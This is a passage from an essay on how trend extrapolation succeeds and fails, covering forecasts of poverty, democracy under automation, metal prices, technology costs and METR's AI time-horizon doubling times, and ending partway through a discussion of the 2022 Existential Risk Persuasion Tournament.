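China's later growth fell between the two kinds of forecast. According to official figures, its economy had grown by about 10% a year for three decades, but grew by a little under 6% a year from 2015 to 2024. Extending the old rate would have greatly overestimated this growth, and the formula would have underestimated it, at about 4%. Pritchett and Summers had said that a sharp slowdown was likely but not inevitable, which was a better forecast than either number.

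Regression to the mean is also a reason to doubt the projection of 15% extreme poverty in 2050. Mahler and colleagues warn that world poverty will rise if the present slowdown continues, but if bad decades are partly bad luck, many countries with stalled growth should do better in the next decade. With the same correlation, a country that had no growth in one decade would be forecast to grow 1.4% a year in the next. This may be too hopeful for countries in long civil wars, whose growth could return to a lower average than the world's. Faster population growth in poor countries would also continue to push the world poverty rate up. So 15% is probably too high, but the evidence on growth doesn't suggest that poverty will fall as fast as it did in the 2000s.

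### The Simon–Ehrlich bet on metal prices

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether natural resources would become scarcer. Ehrlich expected a growing population to drive prices up, while Simon expected people to respond to high prices by finding new supplies and substitutes. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the metals cost more than $1,000 in 1990, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay it.

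The population grew by more than 800 million over the decade, but the real prices of all five metals fell. In October 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had lost about 58% of their real value.

The start date helped Simon. Metal prices were high in 1980 after the commodity booms of the 1970s, and a deep recession soon cut demand. Simon would also have won in the 1990s, but Ehrlich would have won in the 2000s, when China's industrial growth pushed prices up. The investor Jeremy Grantham calculated that if the original bet had run until 2011, Simon would have lost on four of the five metals. The historian Paul Sabin reports in *The Bet* (2013) that when economists reran the bet for every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008, they found that Ehrlich would have won 63% of the time.

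That doesn't show that Ehrlich was right either. The reruns overlap, and a little over a century contains only about ten separate decades, so 63% isn't clearly different from a coin toss. Prices over ten years depend mostly on booms and recessions, while Simon and Ehrlich disagreed about what happens over generations. Agreeing on the dates and the measure in advance made the bet fair, but it was still a poor test of a long-run theory.

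### METR's doubling times

The same problem affects METR's time horizon, which measures the length of tasks that AI can complete and has grown much faster. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6's horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026 and extends it at the doubling time from each base period, counting a working month as 167 hours.

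| Base period | Doubling time | Horizon in December 2026 | When the horizon reaches a month | Horizon in February 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 35 hours | February 2028 | 158 hours |
| From 2023 | 131 days | 60 hours | June 2027 | 570 hours |
| From 2024 | 89 days | 128 hours | January 2027 | 3,600 hours |

After two years, AI would succeed half the time at tasks requiring a month of work under the slowest trend and almost two years of work under the fastest. The starting level is also uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, a twelvefold range equal to about two years of progress at the slowest rate or under one year at the fastest.

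Measurement errors affect the level of METR's time horizons much more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. Systematic errors as large as the differences between people could make every horizon too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, but no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. Starting the trend in 2024 instead of 2019 shortens the doubling time by 55%. The reanalysis could not test whether METR had given harder tasks to stronger people, which might affect the trend.

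Changes in measurement that affect old and new systems differently alter the estimated trend. When METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, its time-horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although most of the systems were the same. In March, METR (2026) corrected a modelling error. The correction cut the estimated horizons of recent systems by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones, which makes the estimated recent trend slightly slower.

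Estimates from short base periods are especially sensitive to changes in the tasks and systems measured. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for 2025 to date, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. Five months later, METR's revised tasks and newer systems gave 89 days for the whole period since 2024.

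Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty changes little as task length rises from 2 to 30 minutes, so horizons were easiest to lengthen in that range. GPT-4's horizon in 2023 was about 3.5 minutes, near the bottom of the range, so base periods that start in 2023 begin just as AI entered it. But this can't explain all of the speed-up. Between February and November 2025, the best horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 113 days, and all of that rise was above the easy range.

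Newer evidence suggests a further acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The plausible range was 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The estimate relies partly on an index that combines many benchmarks, so it doesn't translate directly into time horizons. If the growth of time horizons sped up in proportion, the 89-day doubling time would fall to about 44 days, with a range of 30 to 68. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

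In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast when an AI company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones. Kokotajlo, who had expected this soonest, had given it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. Soon after METR's estimate, all of them expected it in 2027. A base period of about a year had moved their forecasts earlier by a year or more. That is reasonable if AI has begun to speed up its own development, as METR believes, because the older data would then come from before a structural break. But with only a year of data, the new forecasts depend heavily on that explanation being right.

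Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that horizons measured on work inside AI companies are much shorter. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from METR's measure were 33 times as long as those OpenAI found in its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. Real work is messier than METR's tasks, so we should expect some gap. But the gap grew between June and October, which suggests that AI's ability to do real research tasks is improving more slowly than the trend implies.

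Newer measurements won't easily settle which row of the table is right. By the summer of 2026 the forecast in every row had passed 16 hours, the most that METR's current tasks can reliably measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Rules for choosing a base period

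Forecasters can make it harder to pick a convenient start date by applying one rule to every series, such as using all the comparable data, because a choice that makes the poverty trend look better may not do the same for democracy. Stating the base period before calculating anything helps less, since forecasters usually know the history already. Anyone forecasting democracy today knows that it peaked around 2003, so announcing a start date in advance is little evidence that it was chosen fairly.

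A fixed base period can also tie a forecaster to old data after the trend has changed. One answer is to name in advance the events that would prompt a new forecast. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) suggest triggers such as AI completing multiweek software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research. If one of these occurred, planners who expect advanced AI to take a long time would have to revise their assumptions.

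Reporting projections from several base periods shows readers how much the start date matters. But readers may pick the projection they like, and projections from one series can all share its faults, as the four for world poverty do. Forecasters should therefore include at least one projection built from component data, such as figures for individual countries, and say which base period they trust most and why.

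It also helps to keep the forecast short compared with the record, as a rule of thumb perhaps no more than a third as long. That allows 15 years for data starting in 1980 and a little over two for METR's series. People who build power stations or set pension rules need to look further ahead. They can still extend the trend, but with intervals as wide as Müller and Watson's method requires. Even a long record doesn't guarantee an accurate forecast. Modelski and Perry had 160 years of data on democracy, and within 25 years their curve was far too high.

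## Theories of what caused the trends, and whether the causes would last

A trend is a good guide only while its causes last. Modelski and Perry's curve included no explanation of why democracy had spread, so readers could not tell from it what might stop the spread. According to the best-known theories, much of the fall in poverty and the spread of democracy happened because ordinary people's work was valuable, and advanced AI might make that work less valuable.

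### The Lucas critique

The economist Robert Lucas stated this principle formally in 1976. At the time, governments predicted the effects of new policies with large statistical models estimated from past data. Lucas objected that the relationships in these models came from people's decisions, and that people decide differently when the policy changes. Suppose past data show that $y$ moves with $x$:

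$$y = a(\theta)\,x$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policies and technology that people were responding to. Statisticians can estimate $a$ only for the $\theta$ under which the data arose, however much data they have.

Lucas applied this to inflation. Unemployment had tended to be low when inflation was high, which tempted governments to accept more inflation in exchange for jobs. But once firms and workers expect prices to keep rising, they set prices and wages accordingly, and the extra jobs disappear. Fort Knox, the US gold store, is a simpler case. Nobody has ever robbed it, so its records show no link between the number of guards and the number of robberies, and anyone who extrapolated from them would wrongly conclude that the guards could safely be dismissed.

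Lucas wanted economists to model whatever stays the same when policy changes, such as people's preferences. This approach helps only if they identify the right causes. The causes of democracy are much more disputed than the motives of gold thieves, so a causal forecast can easily be less accurate than a plain extrapolation.

### Garfinkel's case that democracy may not last

Ben Garfinkel, who questioned the ancient growth figures, applied causal reasoning to democracy in his 2021 essay *Is Democracy a Fad?* He starts with the historical record, which shows that states have existed for about 5,000 years and that nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last 200. A few small Greek states came close to democracy for a couple of centuries, but states with democratic features tended to lose them as they expanded or came under the control of larger neighbours. No sensible person in the year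 1000 would have predicted democracy's modern surge.

Two centuries is not long for a social trend. Witch-hunting grew rapidly in Europe in the early sixteenth century, killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and had almost vanished by the early eighteenth. Other trends, such as the spread of Christianity and Islam, have lasted much longer.

Garfinkel then imagines the world in 1,000 years, assuming that at least a million people still exist and largely govern themselves. He first gave an 80% chance that the share living in proper democracies would be substantially smaller than it is today. After reading comments on the essay, he lowered this to 65% and called the number "mostly made-up".

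The rule of succession gives similar odds. A trend that has lasted 200 years has a 17% chance of lasting another 1,000, or 41% with the Jeffreys prior, so the chance that it ends within that time is 83% or 59%. This agreement is weak support, because democracy's two centuries included long declines and the rule doesn't take causes into account.

Readers of the essay disputed the reference class. One objected that Garfinkel had not shown how often centuries-long trends reverse, and suggested compiling a database of past trends. Another asked why the record should start with states. By one influential account, hunter-gatherers made decisions together and had no rulers, which would make autocracy the exception in human history, although newer research suggests that many foraging societies were quite unequal. A forecaster could also narrow the class to industrial countries, where democracy is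 common. These choices lead to opposite forecasts, so the forecast depends mostly on why democracy spread when it did.

### Why elites gave people the vote

Garfinkel relies on Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's theory of why elites extend the vote. Britain gave more people the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the elite feared revolution and handed power to people who were likely to tax it because a promise to share its wealth would not have been believable otherwise.

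In their model, the poor can threaten a revolution only in some years, each with probability $q$. The elite can calm them in those years by paying them, but it will stop once the danger has passed, and the poor know this. Let $y$ be a poor family's own income, $T$ the largest yearly transfer that taxes can fund, and $\beta$ the weight people put on next year compared with this one. As a yearly average that counts earlier years more heavily, payments in dangerous years only would leave the family with:

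$$y + T\left[1 - \beta(1-q)\right]$$

Democracy gives the family $y + T$ each year, because poor voters set the tax every year. Suppose $y$ is 10, $T$ is 6 and $\beta$ is 0.9, and a revolution would give the family 14 a year. Democracy then gives the family 16 a year, which is enough to prevent a revolution.

| Chance of a dangerous year | Value of occasional payments | What the elite does |
|---|---|---|
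| 10% | 11.1 | Extends the vote |
| 50% | 13.3 | Extends the vote |
| 80% | 14.9 | Pays the poor and keeps power |

Oddly, the poor are less likely to get the vote if they are well organised. When they can threaten the elite in most years, the elite has to keep paying them, so they can trust its promises without having the vote. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded with a welfare state instead of extending the vote.

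The two economists shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson. In its background paper for the prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) uses the same commitment problem to explain why harmful institutions often persist.

On Garfinkel's reading, industrial elites had less to fear from democracy than landowners did, and refusing it was more dangerous for them. Voters can easily divide up a landowner's estate, but a car factory is worth much less in pieces, and its owner can threaten to build the next one abroad. Industrialists also benefit from schools that train their workers. At the same time, people in cities could gather in threatening crowds, and mass armies gave weapons to commoners.

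### How automation could remove the reasons

Garfinkel expects machines eventually to do all work better and more cheaply than people. Striking or refusing to fight would then be useless. Governments could put down protests with machines, and schools and hospitals would no longer pay for themselves by producing better workers. Most people might live on welfare payments while a few lived on investments, so voters would have more reason to demand redistribution and the rich more reason to resist it. He describes the present as a valley between industrialisation and full automation in which democracy can flourish. Partial automation has been much better for workers, because it often increased demand for the jobs that machines could not yet do.

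Acemoglu and Robinson's model suggests that automating poor people's jobs would not be enough to make elites safe from revolution. In the example, average income is 30 and taxes can transfer at most 30% of the gap between that average and a poor family's income. If automation cuts the family's income from 10 to 2 while the average stays the same, the largest transfer rises to 8.4. Democracy now gives the family 10.4, while a revolution still gives 14, so even giving the poor the vote would no longer prevent one. The elite can ignore the poor only if automation also makes revolution hopeless, for example by replacing police and soldiers who might refuse orders. If work is automated before repression, there could therefore be a period of upheaval before any stable dictatorship.

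Acemoglu and Robinson's model can't be used to predict whether an elite would take the vote back, because they assume that this never happens. They justify the assumption by arguing that it is hard to exclude people once they have voted and formed parties. Garfinkel's forecast for existing democracies depends on excluding them becoming easier.

He also mentions ways automation could help democracy. If it makes everyone much richer, elites could share while giving up less of what they care about. Automated law enforcement and vote counting could protect elections from interference, though similar tools could also protect a dictator.

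### Boix on skills and wealth

Carles Boix, a political scientist at Princeton, puts more weight on the kinds of workers employers need. In *The Varying Fortunes of Democratic Capitalism* (2023), he argues that nineteenth-century factories replaced skilled craftsmen with cheap unskilled labour. The skilled share of American manufacturing workers fell from 39% in 1850 to 23% in 1910. Inequality was high, and elites would not accept full democracy.

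Twentieth-century factories needed people who could read instructions and repair machines, so ordinary wages rose. In England and Wales, the share of income going to the richest tenth fell from almost half in 1914 to less than 30% in the late 1960s. Since about 1980, computers have benefited highly educated workers and replaced routine jobs. Boix links this change to the growth of populism and distrust of politicians.

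A study using data from 1900 to 2017 finds that democracy is more common in richer and more equal countries, and that inequality does less harm to democracy as countries get richer. Its explanation is that extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, so the rich mind taxes less as the country's income rises.

Great wealth from AI might soften elite opposition to redistribution, but the effect may be modest. Boix cites a 2008 study by Richard Layard and colleagues, whose main estimate implies that satisfaction from an income $c$ varies with $-c^{-0.26}$. On that formula, making a rich person ten times richer reduces the satisfaction they lose to a 30% tax by about 45%. If satisfaction rose with the logarithm of income, another common assumption, the loss wouldn't fall at all. On these numbers, some elite opposition would remain.

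Boix expects AI to weaken democracy in some ways and support it in others. Firms that employ few people have little reason to support public schools and hospitals, and their owners can buy political influence. The richest 0.01% of American households gave 10% to 15% of federal campaign contributions until the early 1990s, and 40% in 2012. But a richer country can afford to compensate the people who lose from automation.

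Carles Boix thinks democracy will probably survive in rich countries, where voters can push governments to adapt. In a talk published as GovAI's *Carles Boix and Sir Tim Besley on Democratic Capitalism at the Crossroads*, he compared American income per person of about $2,500 in 1870 with about $30,000 today, both in 1990 dollars. Governments have far more money to work with than they had in the first industrial age. He is more worried about developing countries, which may lose factory jobs and often have no elections to force a response.

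### Armies, schools and information

Von Knebel (2026) reviews a wider set of theories in *Tearing at the Seams?* and is more pessimistic than Boix. The first three causes in the table would explain why democracy arose, and the others would explain why it lasted.

| Suggested cause | What large-scale automation might do |
|---|---|
| Incomes became more equal, and capital could move to escape high taxes | Concentrate wealth among owners of data and computing power |
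| Rulers needed mass armies | Replace soldiers with drones and other autonomous weapons |
| Employers needed educated workers | Do skilled work without them |
| Democracies were better at innovation | Let any government automate research |
| Democracies won more wars | Reduce the value of motivated soldiers |
| Democracies made better use of information | Help dictators process data that overwhelmed Soviet planners |

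The evidence for some of these causes is weak, as von Knebel acknowledges. Studies have produced conflicting results on whether democracies innovate more, and democracies may win wars partly because they choose which wars to fight. The link between armies and voting rights has better support, since most European universal suffrage laws passed around the time of major wars.

Von Knebel doubts that fear of revolution was the main cause of democracy, partly because countries with many privately owned guns are not noticeably more democratic. Gun ownership is a poor test of Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, which concerns how often the poor can organise. If von Knebel is right, though, automating armies would matter more and automating the police less.

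### Reasons to expect democracy to survive

Acemoglu and Robinson discuss three serious alternatives to the bargaining theory: elites came to believe in equality, rival factions within the elite sought new voters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but consider the threat of revolution the main cause in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. Garfinkel admits that industrialisation can't explain why India became a democracy and China did not.

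Another theory, from the political scientists Ben Ansell and David Samuels, is that newly rich people supported democracy to protect their property from rulers. If so, the owners of AI companies might want independent courts and elections even if they needed no workers, because a dictator could seize their companies.

Elites may also have less to fear from voters than the bargaining theory assumes. Acemoglu, Naidu, Robinson and colleagues later found that democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality and does not reduce it everywhere.

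Democracy may also be easier to keep than to create. *How Great is the Current Danger to Democracy?* (Treisman, 2023) attributes much of the recent decline to low incomes and young institutions in countries that became democratic during the third wave. An earlier draft, *Is democracy in danger?* (Treisman, 2021), estimated that the risk of democratic breakdown in the United States was far lower than in any democracy that had failed. The American V-Dem score fell sharply in 2025 without a breakdown, which suggests that wealth and old institutions protect a country better from collapse than from erosion. Von Knebel cites research that wealth makes a decline less likely to start but gives no protection once it has started.

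The Lucas critique applies to these reassuring estimates too, because almost every rich democracy in the data depended on its citizens' work. Oil exporters come closest to having wealth without labour, and Boix notes that they account for most of the rich dictatorships. Norway, however, was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Wealth that needs few workers may therefore do little to create democracy, but it may not destroy democracy where it is well established. So automation is a good reason not to expect democracy to start spreading again, but a much weaker reason to expect it to disappear.

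### Factories and cities as a way out of poverty

The usual explanation for falling poverty starts with people leaving farms for more productive jobs in factories and cities. Suppose a farm worker produces 1 unit a year and a city worker 4, and that 20% of workers are in cities. Average output is 1.6. If 1% of all workers move to a city each year, average output rises by 0.03, or 1.9%, without any new invention. This kind of growth slows down even if nothing goes wrong. When 60% of workers are in cities, the same movement adds only 1.1%, and the growth ends when nobody is left to move.

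The economist Dani Rodrik found in a 2013 study of more than 100 countries that manufacturing productivity in poor countries tends to catch up with that in rich ones, even where the economy as a whole does not. Factories can also sell abroad, so they can keep hiring when local people have little to spend. However, Martin Ravallion and Shaohua Chen found that growth in farming did more than growth in industry to reduce poverty in China after 1980.

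Poor countries' path to growth through manufacturing seems to have narrowed before AI had much effect. In *Premature Deindustrialization* (2016), Rodrik found that manufacturing's share of jobs peaked in Britain, Sweden and Italy when income per person was around $14,000, in 1990 dollars. In India and many African countries, the share seems to have peaked at about $700. He blames labour-saving technology and foreign competition, though Asian exporters largely escaped the problem.

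Nobuya Haraguchi and colleagues were more hopeful in 2017. They found that manufacturing's share of jobs and output worldwide had hardly changed since 1970, but that factories had become concentrated in a few populous countries, above all China. If rising wages push factories out of China, poorer countries might still get them, unless the jobs are automated first.

*Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* (2021), by Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, warns that AI could hurt poor countries. It argues that AI tends to reduce the need for labour and natural resources, the main things these countries have to sell, and favours a few dominant firms, most of them in rich countries. Boix adds that fully automated factories would move closer to rich customers to save on transport. Low wages give poor countries some protection, because moving production saves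 money only if a robot costs less than a worker in Bangladesh plus the shipping.

Estimates of how many jobs machines could take have varied widely. Boix cites a 2016 World Bank estimate that 50% to 60% of jobs in Europe and the United States could be automated over the coming decades, and another 2016 study that put the highly automatable share in rich countries at 9%. Both predate AI systems that can write and program, so neither is a good guide now.

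AI could also make poor people better off without giving them factory jobs. A farmer with a phone could get advice that once required an agronomist, and a clinic without a doctor could get help with diagnosis. AI might also help governments and firms copy the methods of richer countries faster. But people who lose their wages would still need another source of income. A government could tax the gains from AI and share them, but many of the profits would go to companies based abroad. The past fall in poverty is therefore weak evidence about a world in which poor people can't sell their labour, even if total wealth grows quickly.

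### Did phones and the internet cause progress?

Poverty fell while phones spread, but the two trends don't show whether one caused the other. Some of the best evidence comes from places that got a service at different times.

In *The Digital Provide* (2007), Robert Jensen studied fishermen in the Indian state of Kerala as mobile coverage reached one stretch of coast after another. Before they had phones, the fishermen chose a market without knowing its prices, and 5% to 8% of the catch went to waste. Once they could call ahead, the waste disappeared, profits rose by about 8% and consumers paid about 4% less.

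In a 2016 study, Tavneet Suri and William Jack estimated that M-Pesa, the Kenyan service for sending money by phone, had lifted 194,000 households, or 2% of Kenyan households, out of poverty. They compared households according to how many M-Pesa agents had opened nearby. Kalvin Bahia and colleagues followed Nigerian households as mobile internet arrived, and estimated that extreme poverty fell by about four percentage points after one year of coverage and seven after two or more. Phone companies choose where to build, so part of that drop could have come from growth that was about to happen anyway.

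These are valuable gains, but they can't explain most of the fall in world poverty since 1980. China's poverty rate had already fallen a long way before most Chinese people had a phone.

The evidence on democracy is more mixed. Ruben Enikolopov and colleagues studied VK, a Russian social network, during the protests of 2011. VK had spread first to the home towns of its founder's fellow students, so the researchers could compare places where its use differed for reasons that had little to do with politics. They found that a 10% increase in users raised the probability of a protest by 4.6% and the number of protesters by 19%. But VK also increased support for the government, and the protests did not bring democracy to Russia.

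Sergei Guriev and colleagues compared the spread of 3G networks with survey answers from about 840,000 people in 116 countries. Mobile internet access reduced approval of governments only where the internet was uncensored. In Europe, ruling parties lost votes and populist parties gained them. Mobile internet can help democracy by exposing corruption, but it weakens democratic governments as well as dictatorships.

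Access to information also has little effect if people don't use it. In an experiment by Yuyu Chen and David Yang, free tools for evading censorship did not by themselves lead students in Beijing to read politically sensitive news. Adding temporary encouragement did, and it had lasting effects on their political views. None of these studies supports a forecast that better information technology will by itself make countries more democratic.

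### Amodei's forecasts for health, poverty and democracy

*Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes what powerful AI could achieve if everything goes right. Amodei makes separate forecasts for different areas of life instead of assuming that all progress will speed up together, and he calls the details guesses.

He is most confident about health, where he expects AI to compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He suggests that human lifespans could double to 150, which he calls "on trend" because life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 in the twentieth century.

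Predicting large future gains in life expectancy from past gains extends the trend beyond its cause. Most of the past increase came from preventing deaths among children and younger adults. In rich countries, preventing every death before the age of 50 would now add only a few years to life expectancy. Doubling it again would require slowing ageing. AI might make that possible, but the twentieth-century record is not evidence that it will.

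Amodei is less sure about poverty, because economic growth depends on institutions and human decisions as well as inventions. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in developing countries, which would multiply incomes about sixfold in ten years. China's growth of about 10% a year, the best case on record, multiplied its economy by only 2.6 in a decade.

He sees nothing inherent in AI that favours democracy. Better medicine is useful under any government, but AI can help dictators spread propaganda and watch their citizens as easily as it can help voters. He therefore wants democracies to lead in developing it. Forecasting democracy separately fits the evidence better than a single forecast of progress would, since neither phones nor the internet has reliably favoured democracy.

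In his later essays, Amodei pays more attention to what could go wrong. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he still believes that humanity can succeed, but thinks it is unclear whether political and social systems are mature enough to handle the power they are about to receive. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he warns that Congress can take several years to pass a law, long enough for AI to go from "an amusing toy" to something that reshapes society.

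In September 2026 Amodei published another essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. *Dario Amodei pide que se frene el desarrollo de la IA* (Puel, 2026) presented it as a call to slow AI development and asked whether he was changing his position. Amodei has not withdrawn his forecast of AI's benefits, but he has become more worried about how little time there is to prepare.

Amodei's critics doubt that a lead for democratic countries would protect democracy. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't just stop while China continues, but asks why we should assume the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to decide the contest. In November Amodei repeated that legitimate democratic processes must govern AI. The journalist Garrison Lovely replied that nobody had voted for machines that replace people, and in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception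 of Democracy* (2026) he considers a truly democratic approach incompatible with building them. If Acemoglu and Robinson are right, voters will have less power to make demands once the machines arrive, which gives them a practical reason to settle this beforehand.

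## Tests of trend forecasts on technologies and on AI

Anyone can score a dated forecast once the date arrives, even if people still disagree about why the trend held. The failed projections of poverty, democracy and internet use are too few to show how often extrapolation works. Larger tests exist for technology costs, where researchers can check thousands of forecasts against past data, and for AI, where several groups have quantified its progress since 2022.

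### A backtest on 53 technologies

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested cost forecasts for 53 technologies, ranging from transistors and DNA sequencing to milk and beer. For many past dates, they forecast a technology's later costs using only the few years of data before that date, then compared the forecasts with the real costs.

They treated cost as a random walk with drift. If $y_t$ is the logarithm of cost in year $t$:

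$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average yearly change, which is negative for a technology that is getting cheaper, and $n_t$ is that year's random shock. Someone who fits a straight line through the data treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk each year starts from wherever the last one ended, so shocks accumulate. The forecaster therefore starts from the latest cost and applies the average of the last $m$ yearly changes. If the shocks are independent and have a standard deviation of $K$, the expected squared error $\tau$ years ahead is:

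$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from future shocks. The second comes from estimating the drift from only $m$ changes, and it grows with the square of the horizon because the same error in the drift is added every year. The table applies the formula to a technology with yearly shocks of about 10%. An error factor of 1.5 means the actual cost is typically 50% above the forecast or a third below it.

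| Years ahead | Error factor, trend from 5 yearly changes | Error factor, trend from 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| 5 | 1.37 | 1.29 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1.50 |
| 20 | 2.72 | 1.96 |

Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each from only six years of data. The errors grew with the horizon at about the rate the formula implies, but the squared errors were roughly twice as large as it predicts, because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once they allowed for that, a single formula described the errors for all 53 technologies. Forecasts up to 11 years ahead showed no significant bias, but over longer periods costs fell slightly more slowly than predicted.

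Longer records also gave better forecasts, which suggests that a technology's rate of improvement is fairly stable. The world poverty rate is different, because including data from before 2015 makes estimates of its current rate of change less accurate.

Even so, a stable trend leaves a wide range of possible outcomes. The price of solar modules fell by about 10% a year from 1980 to 2013, when it reached $0.82 per watt. Farmer and Lafond's figures for solar give a median forecast of about $0.15 per watt for 2030, with a 95% range from $0.02 to about $1.10. They gave a 5% chance that modules would be no cheaper in 2030 than in 2013. Technologies that improved faster also varied more from year to year, so forecasts from a steep trend like AI's might need an even wider range.

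Under Wright's law, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time its cumulative production doubles. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that forecasts based on this law were only slightly better than forecasts based on time alone, and that the two usually erred in the same direction.

### Experts against simple models

Most organisations that want a technology forecast ask experts. Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, tested whether experts predict costs more accurately than models that extend past data. They took experts' forecasts for six energy technologies, produced their own using simple models based on time or on production, and compared both with costs in 2019.

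The models' ranges contained the real cost much more often than the experts' ranges did, and the models' middle forecasts were closer for five of the six technologies. The experts had generally given narrower ranges, a sign of overconfidence. But both methods overestimated costs for five of the six, probably because government policies and growing markets had caused a structural break across the energy sector that made progress faster.

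The comparison covers only six technologies, one final year and forecasts of no more than ten years. Some causes affected more than one of the technologies, so they amount to fewer than six independent tests. The researchers warn against concluding that models usually beat experts, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a summary from CMCC, an Italian climate research centre. But the pessimism about costs lasted. *Clean technology cost projections* reports that many projections for solar power and batteries were still too high years later.

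### What the well-recorded technologies leave out

Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that showed no statistically significant improvement. These included crude oil, petrol, maize, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The remaining 53 can't show how often a new technology will improve at all, because Farmer and Lafond kept only technologies that had improved.

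Farmer and Lafond also applied this condition with hindsight, using each technology's full record. If a product got cheaper for ten years and then more expensive for ten, forecasts made in the first decade would have been badly wrong. But the product might have failed the test for improvement, and those forecasts would then have been left out of the results. The findings held when they removed half of the 53 technologies at random, but that check still leaves out the 13 they had excluded.

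Leaving out failures doesn't always make extrapolation look better. For several decades, experts' forecasts of American nuclear costs were too low by a factor of about three, and simply extending the rise in costs would probably have been more accurate.

The sample depends on what people happened to record. About three-quarters of the 53 technologies are industrial chemicals and metals, many of them from a consulting firm's book published in 1972. Technologies that never reached the market seldom have long price records. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* says that new technologies lack the data needed to fit a curve. *The structure of technological learning*, a paper on machines that make hydrogen from water, adds that forecasters can't be sure which form of curve to fit.

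Forecasters can avoid this problem by asking experts about things they can judge. The geothermal paper describes a method in which experts rate how complex a technology is and how much each unit needs customising. The forecaster then uses the typical rate of improvement for similar technologies. This is reference-class forecasting again, with the class chosen by features that affect cost. For wind and two kinds of solar power, the resulting cost ranges overlapped with real costs by 83% to 100%.

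AI benchmark scores are well recorded but cover only a few years, and researchers tend to retire a benchmark once AI systems can solve nearly all of it. General intelligence has no agreed measure to extend. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues (2020) suggest that the lack of such a measure explains the poor record of early AI forecasts, most of which concerned machine intelligence in general. They describe one exception. In 1995 the textbook authors Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig extended the trend in the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and correctly predicted that a program would overtake the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997.

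### The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The first large test of modern AI forecasts was part of a tournament about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, recruited 169 people in 2022. About half were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record on short-range questions, mainly about world affairs. The rest were specialists in AI, nuclear weapons, climate and other risks. They spent four months forecasting and debating, with rewards for accuracy and for arguments that improved other people's forecasts (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*). The forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

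The debate did little to narrow the disagreement between the two groups. According to Longterm Wiki, the median specialist put the risk of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The groups also disagreed about when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. According to *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, superforecasters gave this about a 1% chance by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. Specialists gave it a 9% chance by 2030. Less than three months later, Samotsvety, another group of experienced forecasters, put the chance of AGI by 2030 at 31%, so forecasting skill did not necessarily lead to a low estimate.

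By 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the 172 questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups did badly on the four about AI capabilities. The table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
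| Score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test in many subjects | 7.2% | 25.0% |
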